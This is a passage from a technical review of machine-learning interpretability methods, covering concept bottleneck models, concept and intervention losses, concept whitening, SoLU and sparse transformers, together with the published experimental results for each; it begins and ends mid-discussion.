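Much of the difference between the datasets comes from the completeness ceiling, the best accuracy possible from the true concept values alone. Radiologists use these same ten features to assign a Kellgren-Lawrence grade, so the concepts nearly determine the grade.

How Koh and colleagues prepared the data brought the two models' results even closer. The Osteoarthritis Initiative had assessed most of the concepts only in patients who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. Following an earlier study, Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero for everyone else. This made it impossible to distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees by their concepts, so they merged the two grades. If they had kept the grades separate, the bottleneck's maximum accuracy would have been lower, while the unconstrained network could still have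 learned the difference from the X-ray.

Because the restriction did little harm, the bottleneck could benefit from the extra labels. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the knee data did as well as the unconstrained network trained on all of it. This could matter in medicine, where a new training example may require an invasive procedure but a doctor already looking at an X-ray can add ten labels with fairly little extra effort.

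Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the answer. They compared how far each model's squared error exceeds the lowest possible value. As the number of training examples grows,

excess error of the independent bottleneck / excess error of the unconstrained model ≤ ((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

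where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of values in the input, and σ_C² and σ_Y² measure the noise in the concepts and in the answer. Suppose k/d is 0.01. If the answer is four times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.04 + 1)/5, or about 0.21. If the concepts are four times as noisy as the answer, the limit is about 0.80. The bottleneck helps most when the concepts are few and clean. But the analysis assumes a complete list of concepts, so it says nothing about the cost of leaving one out.

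Extra labels helped much less on the bird dataset. The joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the unconstrained network when training data were scarce, but less accurate on the full dataset.

The highest accuracy possible on the bird task depends on which concept labels count as true. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that every species has a unique combination of concepts after the majority vote, so a predictor given the true values could reach 100%. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, likewise treat the 112 concepts as a complete description of the task.

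If so, missing concepts cannot explain the lost accuracy, and the most likely explanation is mistakes in recognising the concepts that were included. An error rate of 3.4% across 112 concepts means nearly four wrong values per photograph on average. Shin and colleagues found that even one wrong value raised the species error by 25%. If the mistakes were independent, only about 2% of photographs would have no wrong values. Yet the bottlenecks named at least about 76% of the birds correctly, so either the mistakes cluster in difficult photographs or f can still predict the right species when several values are wrong.

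However, the voted labels describe a species, not what is visible in a particular picture. A photograph of a bird from behind still has a label for the colour of its belly. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with the crowdworkers' original ones and found that the two sets agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. They then trained classifiers to name the species from the original labels alone, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. This is only a rough ceiling, because the crowdworkers made mistakes and a photograph shows shades of colour that yes-or-no labels leave out.

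Even so, Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks were right about twice as often. They also matched the voted labels about 97% of the time, far more often than a model that predicted only the visible features would have. Most plausibly, g partly recognised the species and then predicted its typical features. This would also explain why joint training, in which the species labels also influence g, gave a slightly lower concept error on the birds than sequential training did. A bottleneck limited to what a person could see in each photograph would probably have lost far more than 2.4 points.

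## Does a concept loss without a bottleneck make internal concepts legible?

Koh and colleagues' most accurate bird classifier was a multitask model with a concept loss but no bottleneck, so its predictions did not have to depend on the concepts it learned. The same problem can arise whenever a model is trained to learn concepts but not required to use them in its predictions.

### Learning a concept without using it

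Suppose a network has to distinguish two species, one with striped wings and one with plain wings. Its last layer has two units. The concept loss trains unit s to match the label "striped wing", while unit t is free to represent anything. Since stripes identify the species, the task loss has led t to detect them too, so both units are normally 1 for a striped bird and 0 for a plain one. The network then computes a score for the striped species and turns it into a probability:

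score = a·s + b·t, and probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − score)).

Whenever a + b = 4, striped birds get a score of 4 and plain birds a score of 0, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. A network with a = 4 and b = 0 therefore has the same task loss as one with a = 0 and b = 4. They also have the same concept loss, which depends only on s. But if a person changes s from 1 to 0 for a striped bird, the probability falls from 88% to 12% in the first network and stays at 88% in the second, whose answer depends only on t.

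Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies a term that is equal for both networks. A bottleneck would solve the problem by removing t. Without one, a real layer has hundreds of free units, which could respond to bill colour or the kind of tree the species prefers instead of stripes.

An intervention can show whether a network uses a concept, but only if the change happens at a point in the network that feeds the prediction. Some published tests don't meet that condition.

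### Concepts as a secondary task

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, added a concept branch to a standard image network. The main classifier works directly from the network's features. The branch turns the same features into one number per concept, and a second, simpler classifier predicts the answer from those numbers alone. The training objective is

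L = L_task + α · L_rec + β · L_fid + μ · L_concept.

L_concept penalises concept values that differ from the human labels. L_fid penalises disagreement between the two classifiers. L_rec penalises errors when another network reconstructs the image from the concept values, which is meant to make those values describe the image. Without concept labels, μ is zero and the "concepts" are whatever numbers keep the other terms low.

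One test dataset, AwA2, has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 labelled attributes. The main classifier was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a concept bottleneck built on the same type of network. On an older version of the CUB bird dataset, with only 6,033 photographs, the figures were 65.3% and 64.2%. Without concept labels, the main classifier's accuracy was 81.0% on the animals and 63.1% on the birds, so the labels again seem to have helped.

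However, Sarkar and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the same network trained on the task loss alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the concept branch affects accuracy. The branch may reduce it somewhat, since a version without the reconstruction term was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Training also took about 1.5 times as much time and memory as training the bottleneck, mainly because of the reconstruction network, which isn't needed after training.

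The two classifiers gave the same answer for 97.2% of the animals and 95.9% of the birds. When the researchers set the highest concept values to zero, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 35.9% on the animals and from 62.6% to 32.6% on the birds. They take such a fall as evidence that the concepts faithfully explain the model's decisions.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the accuracy that fell was that of the second classifier. Its only input is the concept values, so it was bound to do worse without the most active ones. The main classifier never receives these values, so setting them all to zero would not change its answer. The high rate of agreement also doesn't show that both classifiers work in the same way. In the example with s and t, a classifier that uses only s agrees with one that uses only t on every normal photograph.

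### Rotating a layer to match the concepts

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, put the concepts inside the main network, where later layers receive them. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. In an ordinary network, these coordinates are correlated, and the axes may not correspond to anything a person could name. Chen and colleagues replace one of the network's normalisation layers, which only rescale the activations, with a module that works in two steps.

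The first step, whitening, computes ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where z is the activation and μ is the average activation. The matrix W makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them all the same spread. Rotating the whitened points preserves both properties, so the axes can point in any direction as long as they stay perpendicular. The second step uses this freedom to find the rotation that maximises

Σ_j (average of q_j · ψ(z) over example images of concept j),

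where q_j is the axis reserved for concept j. If the first concept is "airplane", the rotation turns the first axis towards the region where pictures of airplanes lie.

This differs from an ordinary auxiliary term because training alternates between the two objectives instead of weighting one against the other with a λ. Training on the task loss adjusts the network's weights while the rotation stays fixed. After every 20 batches of training images, training on the concept examples adjusts the rotation while everything else stays fixed. The concept examples can come from a different dataset, so the main training images don't need concept labels.

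Chen and colleagues tested the module on Places365, a dataset for recognising 365 kinds of scene. They used three concepts at a time from a list of 80 objects, such as "person" and "bed". They took four trained networks, replaced one layer in each, and trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by −0.6 to +0.2 percentage points. They report that accuracy also changed little with other numbers of concepts.

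The accuracy probably held up because a rotation discards no information and the next layer can adapt to it. Naming three axes also leaves the rest of a large layer available for other information, whereas a concept bottleneck with only three concepts could hardly recognise 365 kinds of scene.

Chen and colleagues also trained a network with a concept loss on some of the layer's units, without whitening. They measured how similar the layer's activations were for pictures of different concepts, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. The average was around 0.74 for both the ordinary network and the one with the concept loss, compared with 0.05 after concept whitening. A concept loss can teach a few units to recognise concepts while the layer still produces similar activations for different concepts. The low figure for whitening is less surprising, since the method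 is designed to remove correlations.

To test whether the network used a concept, they shuffled the values on that concept's axis among the test images and divided the resulting loss by the original one. A ratio of 1 means the shuffling made no difference. For the scene "airfield", shuffling the "airplane" axis raised the loss much more than shuffling unrelated axes did. For "bedroom", the "airplane" axis had a ratio close to 1. This is better evidence than Sarkar and colleagues offer, because the shuffled values go on to the layers that make the prediction.

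Shuffling shows that an axis matters, but not that a higher "airplane" value makes "airfield" more likely by a predictable amount. The network may also get further information about airplanes from the unnamed axes, because uncorrelated quantities can still be related. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x².

An axis may also represent something other than its label. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the images with the highest "airplane" values mostly showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis. They rightly see this as a useful discovery about how early layers approximate complex concepts, but anyone who took the label literally would be misled. In the 16th layer the top images did show the right objects,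 but a sunset moved up the "airplane" ranking in the later layers, perhaps because the network was using sky to detect airplanes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that making all the axes uncorrelated may be too strict for concepts that usually occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky".

### Penalising reliance on the wrong feature

Some auxiliary loss terms constrain what the prediction depends on instead of what the network can recognise. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross and colleagues have a person mark the parts of an input that shouldn't matter, then penalise the network if its answer is sensitive to them. This suits a photograph in which the background gives away the species, since the background has its own pixels. But marking pixels can't tell the network to use a digit's shape and ignore its colour, because both are in the same pixels.

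Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, replace the marked pixels with a direction in the network's activations. To find the direction for "red", they collect pictures of red patches and patches of other colours, and train a linear classifier to separate the activations these produce. The direction v at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the one in which an activation becomes more "red". They then add the term

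L_C = |cos(∇L, v)|,

where ∇L is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the loss fastest. For example, if ∇L is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6, so making the activation slightly redder changes the loss. If ∇L is (0, 5), the cosine is zero and a small step towards red has no effect. The total objective is L_task + λ · L_C. Using 1 − L_C instead makes the network more sensitive to the concept.

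A network trained only on red zeros may not distinguish "red" from "zero", so its own direction for red is unreliable. Gupta and colleagues therefore take the direction from a larger network trained on many more images and translate it into the smaller network's activations. They also compute ∇L from a different loss, the distance between an image's activation and typical activations for its class, which lets them apply the penalty in an intermediate layer.

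The comparison used images of handwritten digits. Each training set contained a shortcut, such as a different colour for every digit, that did not hold in the test set.

| Shortcut in the training data | Task loss alone | Pixel penalty | Concept-direction penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the digit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| Grey patch near the border | 52.8% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
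| Texture of the digit | 11.2% | 11.4% | 48.8% | 56.6% |

The pixel penalty worked almost perfectly when the shortcut had its own pixels, but had almost no effect when the shortcut was part of the digit. The concept direction helped in all three cases. Even with both penalties, the network misread about half of the recoloured digits, so it had not learned to recognise shapes as well as an ordinary digit classifier does.

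The result also depends on where the concept direction comes from. Accuracy on the recoloured digits was 41.8% with a direction from the larger network, 27.0% with one from the biased network itself, and 23.6% with one from a small network trained only on grey digits.

These tests don't measure any loss of accuracy on ordinary data, because every test set was designed so that relying on the shortcut would cause errors. Gupta and colleagues also tried a task without a test set of this kind, in which the model separates a picture into the colours of its surfaces and the light falling on them. A penalty that discouraged the surface colours from changing with the light reduced the error in those colours from 0.066 to 0.052, while the error in the lighting stayed at 0.027. Additional training without the penalty increased both errors.

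Gupta and colleagues report a sensitivity score as evidence that the networks relied less on the unwanted concepts. The score measures how the output responds to small steps in the concept's direction. For colour it fell from 0.52 to 0.21, but this is weak evidence because the penalty acts on almost the same quantity. The score also tracked behaviour poorly. For the grey patches it fell only from 0.57 to 0.45, although accuracy rose from 53% to 99%. Another test used faces, and all the women in the training pictures were young and all the men old. The score for age fell from 0.78 to 0.13, but accuracy on old women and young men rose only from 56.9% to 63%.

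The accuracy on recoloured digits is more convincing. A network that still identified digits by colour would have got nearly all of them wrong, so the penalty changed what the network used. But it is easier to check that a network ignores colour than that it uses "striped wing" as the label suggests. The penalty also covers only small changes along one direction in one layer, so the network may still use colour through other combinations of units.

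### Rewarding the right response to a correction

The two networks in the striped-wing example had the same task loss and the same concept loss, but a further loss term can distinguish them. Suppose the network misreads the wing in one photograph out of ten, so that both s and t have the wrong value. During training, an engineer replaces s with the true label, has the network recompute its answer and penalises any mistakes. With a = 4 and b = 0, the corrected network gives the right species a probability of 88%. With a = 0 and b = 4, the correction has no effect, and the right species gets a probability of only 12%.

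This new loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species. Averaged over all the photographs, it is 0.13 for the first network, 0.33 for the second, and 0.18 for a network that relies equally on both units (a = b = 2). Training now favours the network that uses s. The term works only because some values of s are wrong. If s always matched its label, replacing it would not change the loss, and the networks would still be tied.

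Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply this idea to networks that have no concept units at all. They first train a probe q to read the concepts from the activation z of one layer, using a small set of labelled examples. To set the concepts to new values c′, they search for a new activation z′ that minimises

λ · L_concept(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′),

where d is the distance between the two activations. The first part makes the probe read the desired values, and the second keeps the change small. They then feed z′ into the remaining layers to get a new answer.

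They define a network's intervenability as the average task loss before such a change minus the average task loss after it. If correcting the concepts lowers the loss from 0.9 to 0.6, the intervenability is 0.3. Their fine-tuning method adjusts the layers after z to lower the task loss on the corrected activations, and leaves the earlier layers and the probe unchanged.

Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same trained network, one with an ordinary concept loss and the other with the intervention loss. They also trained a joint concept bottleneck. The table gives the results on artificial tabular data and on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, before any corrections. Each number is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

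| Model | Concepts, artificial data | Answer, artificial data | Concepts, X-rays | Answer, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 0.716 | 0.686 | 0.743 | 0.789 |
| Fine-tuned with concept loss | 0.784 | 0.687 | 0.748 | 0.785 |
| Fine-tuned with intervention loss | 0.716 | 0.695 | 0.744 | 0.808 |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 0.837 | 0.713 | 0.744 | 0.765 |

On the artificial data, the concept loss made the concepts much easier to read without changing the quality of the answers, but correcting the concepts helped this network less than it helped the original one. The intervention loss did not make the concepts easier to read, because it did not change the earlier layers, but it made corrections about as useful as they were in the bottleneck. These results are the clearest evidence from the five methods that a network can represent a concept more accurately without relying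 on it more.

The chest X-rays gave a similar result. Correcting the concepts helped the unconstrained network only after it was fine-tuned with the intervention loss, and it then did better than the bottleneck. Even before any corrections, the fine-tuned network did better than the unconstrained one. On CIFAR-10, the intervention loss slightly lowered the score for the answer, from 0.879 to 0.873, while the ordinary concept loss lowered it to 0.870. On AwA2, every version of the network scored between 0.996 and 0.997.

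However, the X-ray task was an easy test of corrections. The network had to predict whether a scan showed any finding, and the concepts were the individual findings, such as edema or a fracture, so their true values almost determine the answer. The result shows that the fine-tuned network uses information it is given, but a diagnosis that depends on several findings in a complicated way would be a harder test.

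The method needs far fewer concept labels than a bottleneck. On the artificial data, corrections still had a clear effect when the labelled set was cut to 0.5% of its original size. Only the fine-tuning needs concept labels, so a hospital could start from an existing network and ask radiologists to label a modest number of scans.

Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the later layers only on edited activations, but in normal use those layers receive unedited ones. The same weights process both, so a strong response to edits suggests that the concepts matter in normal use too. This is uncertain because an edited activation may be unlike anything the network would produce from a real image. Madsen and colleagues exclude edits outside the training range for that reason.

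### Using the intervention loss without a concept loss

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga applies a similar loss during the main training of image classifiers. The term is the task loss after replacing every concept value with its true label:

L_int = L_task(prediction with all concepts corrected, y).

One experiment used the CUB birds with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The network's last layer had 22 units for these concepts and 500 free units, so it could easily answer without using the concepts. With only a task loss and a concept loss, correcting the concepts did not improve its answers. With L_int added at a weight of 5, corrections helped substantially. Before any corrections, the network was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck restricted to the 22 concepts. Its concept predictions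 were about as good as the bottleneck's, at 0.937 and 0.939 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale.

Espinosa Zarlenga also examined the final layer's weights. For each species, he counted how many of the five units with the largest weights were also among the bottleneck's top five. The average overlap was 2.0 out of 5 without L_int and 4.3 with it, close to the 4.5 between two bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point. As in the striped-wing example, the intervention loss shifted weight from the free units to the named ones.

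But the free units still matter, because without them the network could not have beaten the bottleneck by nearly 26 points. Many small weights can together outweigh five large ones, so someone who looks only at the top five may misunderstand why the network chose a species. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partially explain such a network and argues that this is unavoidable when the list of concepts is incomplete.

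He then removed the concept loss. He chose 22 units in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network and, during training, replaced their values with the true concept labels when computing L_int. Although no part of the objective trained these units to predict the concepts, the network learned to respond to corrections, and the units predicted their concepts with an average score of 0.808. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that this happens because training tends to find simple solutions. Once the final layer has learned to read "striped wing" from a particular unit, the simplest way for the earlier layers to be useful is to put information about stripes in that unit.

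A score of 0.808 is well below 0.937, so these units often disagree with their labels. An engineer who wants the values to be accurate as well as influential still needs the concept loss. The extra computation is small because only the part of the network after the concept units runs a second time. For one type of model, this added 10% to the training time.

Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern on four other image tasks, with some exceptions. One task had 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 pictures of each, so he randomly switched off 75% of the free units during training to keep the network from memorising pictures. On a version of AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 attributes, the intervention loss made some bottlenecks more accurate at first, but their accuracy fell as he corrected their concepts. In these models, a correction overwrites any other information that the concept value carries.

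Intervention losses also reward something narrower than legibility. They use photographs with known concepts and species, so they can reward a network for predicting the right species after a correct concept value replaces a wrong one. They can't do the same for a hypothetical change, such as removing a striped bird's stripes, because nobody has labelled the species of the altered bird. A network could therefore respond well to corrections but unpredictably to hypothetical changes.

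Laguna and colleagues, like Espinosa Zarlenga, tested their losses on tabular data and image classifiers, not on language models that predict the next word. The hypothetical case matters more for language models, because people often want to change a concept, such as the tone of a reply, when its current value isn't a mistake. Madsen and colleagues include steering losses in their language model's training for such changes.

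## Do penalties that name no concepts produce legible parts?

Concept losses and intervention losses require someone to decide in advance which concepts matter. Another approach is to favour a simple internal structure, such as few active units or few connections, and let people name whatever appears. This needs no concept labels and can reveal concepts nobody would have listed. But a mathematically simple structure may not be easy for a person to understand, and no label ties any unit to a meaning.

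Neurons, the units of a layer, often respond to several unrelated things, and there is also reason to expect that a constraint preventing this would make a network's predictions worse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars. They suspect that networks have more features to represent than neurons. A network can fit them all in by storing each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns rarely interfere because most features are absent from most inputs. If this idea, the superposition hypothesis, is right, mixing features helps the network predict.

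### Independence is not enough

Early work tried to make a network's variables independent of one another. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image x into a short list of numbers z with some random noise, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from z. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained such networks to minimise

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

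Here q(z|x) is the distribution of z that the encoder produces for the image x, p(z) is a fixed distribution in which the numbers in z are independent, and KL measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1. With a larger β, individual numbers in z often came to control one recognisable property, such as the angle of a chair. The rebuilt images also became blurrier, because a larger β removes detail from z.

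Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone cannot pick out the properties a person would name. Suppose pictures of birds vary only in stripe width, z₁, and bill length, z₂. The two are independent and follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now describe each bird with two other numbers:

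u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The values in u are also independent and follow the same bell curve. We can recover z from u, so a decoder that first converts u back to z produces the same pictures equally often. We therefore can't tell from unlabelled pictures whether z or u is the right description. But u₁ isn't legible, because raising it by 1 increases both stripe width and bill length by 0.71.

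The proof covers any two or more independent continuous variables. Such variables always have infinitely many alternative descriptions in which every new variable depends on every old one, so choosing the right description takes a further assumption about the data or the model. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to tell without labels which models had separated the properties well.

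A β-VAE's encoder usually adds noise to each number separately. This further assumption favours some sets of axes over others, though not necessarily the ones a person would name. Concept whitening leaves the same freedom to rotate the axes, and Chen and colleagues used labelled pictures to choose the rotation.

Another possible assumption is sparsity, which means that most concepts are absent from most inputs. A bird whose only unusual feature is its stripes might then have z = (1, 0). The alternative description of the same bird, u = (0.71, 0.71), has two nonzero numbers instead of one, so a constraint that favours few nonzero numbers favours z.

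### Making neurons compete

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied this idea to language models of up to 50 billion parameters. They changed the activation function, the fixed rule that processes each neuron's value before passing it on. Their rule, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where softmax turns a list of values into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest values. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature keeps its strength if it occupies one neuron and loses most of it if it is spread over four, so training tends to put features on single neurons.

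To test whether this worked, some of the researchers examined random neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading passages that activated it strongly. If a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, they counted the neuron as interpretable. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

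On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after SoLU. The models then performed like standard ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training took less than 1% longer.

However, normalisation rescales each list of values to a standard size. It turns both (0.02, −0.02) and (2, −2) into (1, −1), so a pattern that SoLU has suppressed can regain its strength. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the network was using this rescaling to keep some features spread across many neurons. One of them sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word after normalisation than before. He sorted the passages informally and knew which examples were which, but the difference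 was large.

SoLU therefore did little harm to performance partly because it prevented so little. It made some features easier to see but moved others into small activations, where a researcher might overlook them. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, but they later lost confidence in their measure. A neuron's strongest activations may have a single meaning while its weaker ones do not, especially when the model's design favours clean strong activations.

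A stricter rule sets the small activations to exactly zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer language models on short children's stories. In each layer they changed in their main model, only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons keep their values at any point in the text. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each of 100 random neurons from the passages that activated it most. The language model then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same task loss and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.7% for neurons from an ordinary model of the same width, so most of the improvement came from the limit on active neurons.

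The ordinary model with the same task loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the limit had to be offset with eight times as many neurons. From 35 models of different widths and limits, Korznikov and colleagues estimated the loss as

L ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the width of the layer divided by 256 and K is the number of neurons that stay active. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. That is a moderate price, but nobody knows whether the formula holds for models that have to handle more than children's stories. The interpretability test also drew its active passages in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so it says less about weak activations.

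Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary, narrower layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the narrower layer combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons, much as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

### Removing most of the connections

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a person may be unable to follow how thousands of them interact. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore restricted the connections. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code.

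After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep starts at 100% and falls steadily over roughly the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in patterns spread over many other neurons. They also let only about a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero. Both limits are restrictions, with no λ to trade them off against the task loss. They also tried a penalty on a smooth approximation to the number of nonzero weights, but this gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

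They measured interpretability on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how it opened. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They froze the other units at their average activations and set a target task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining units form a circuit, and the score is the number of nonzero weights connecting them, averaged over the tasks.

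The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with a similar loss on Python code. Freezing only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on them.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines the closing mark.

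A circuit for nested lists provided a better test because it let the researchers predict a mistake. The model has to close the inner list with one bracket and the outer list with another. It estimates the nesting depth from the average number of opening brackets in the text so far. In a long list, the other text lowers this average, so the researchers expected the model to add too few closing brackets. It did, even with all its units in place, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

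These examples were favourable because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple. Interpreting each one by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. In circuits for more complex tasks, a concept was often still spread over several units that also did other things.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models offer a better trade-off. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits, since the same number of connections could be spread over more neurons. More training data also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

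The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Computer chips multiply numbers in large blocks, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the gap but don't expect it to close, and they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 review.

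### Checking the circuits

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the whole model does it. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on three tasks with ordinary English sentences, and in most cases also found smaller circuits in sparse models. He then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Nothing in the training text would have taught the model this rule. He still found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 units for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

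Another of his tasks used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun has to match the first name. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Many of the circuits got nearly all of these same-gender sentences wrong, so although they were small and readable, they described a method the model wasn't using.

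Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. He set the deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing produced smaller circuits than averaging would have, but he thinks averaging might have produced more faithful ones. This objection does not apply to the mistake with nested lists, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it in the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "before a verb of speech". To check the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it does not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by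 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies recovers 0.008, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. They accepted a rule only if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect on text the language model had not used to write it, and applied to no more than half of the text.

By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models had a reliable description. In the fairest comparison, between two models from Drori with the same architecture and training text, the share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparse training therefore made individual weights easier to describe, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the test. But most nonzero weights had no reliable description, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

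### Favouring simple explanations

Other penalties leave a network's internal structure alone and make its predictions easier to summarise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, wrote the prediction as

f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) · h_i(x),

where one part of the network computes the concept values h_i and another computes a relevance score θ_i for each. This resembles a linear model whose weights can differ from one input to the next. Without a further constraint, the scores would explain nothing. Every h_i could be 1 for every image, and the scores could do all the work, as in any ordinary network.

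They therefore added the penalty

‖∇f(x) − Σ_i θ_i(x) · ∇h_i(x)‖,

where ∇ gives the effect of small changes to the input. By the product rule this equals ‖Σ_i h_i(x) · ∇θ_i(x)‖, so it is small when small changes to the input barely affect the scores. A score of 3 then means that a small change to the image that raises the concept value by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.3. A stronger penalty made the explanations more stable but reduced accuracy.

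The objective also includes a reconstruction term like the one Sarkar and colleagues used. The concepts have no names, so people interpret each one by looking at the examples with the highest values. As with the test for SoLU, the strongest examples may not represent the rest. Sinha and Zhang consider models with unlabelled concepts less trustworthy than ones with labelled concepts, because nobody controls what the unlabelled concepts represent.

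In *Beyond Sparsity* (2018), Wu, Hughes and colleagues penalised networks that a decision tree can't imitate with a few questions. During training, they fitted a tree to the network's current predictions and counted the average number of questions needed to reach a prediction. If the tree needs one question for 80 of 100 patients and three for the other 20, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. This average changes in jumps as the network's weights change, so ordinary training can't reduce it directly. They therefore trained a second network to estimate it from the weights, and penalised the estimate.

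On medical tasks such as predicting outcomes for patients with sepsis or HIV, these networks were more accurate than networks with standard penalties on the size of their weights when both had to be simple enough for a small decision tree to imitate. But the tree doesn't always give the same answer as the network, so the reasoning a doctor reads in the tree may not be what produced a particular prediction.

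Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, pulled a network towards a readable model that they had trained beforehand. The task was to predict whether a patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would die within five years of diagnosis. The data covered 812 patients at Helsinki University Hospital. The readable model was a logistic regression on just two features, age and LDH, an enzyme measured in the blood. The network received 18 features and minimised

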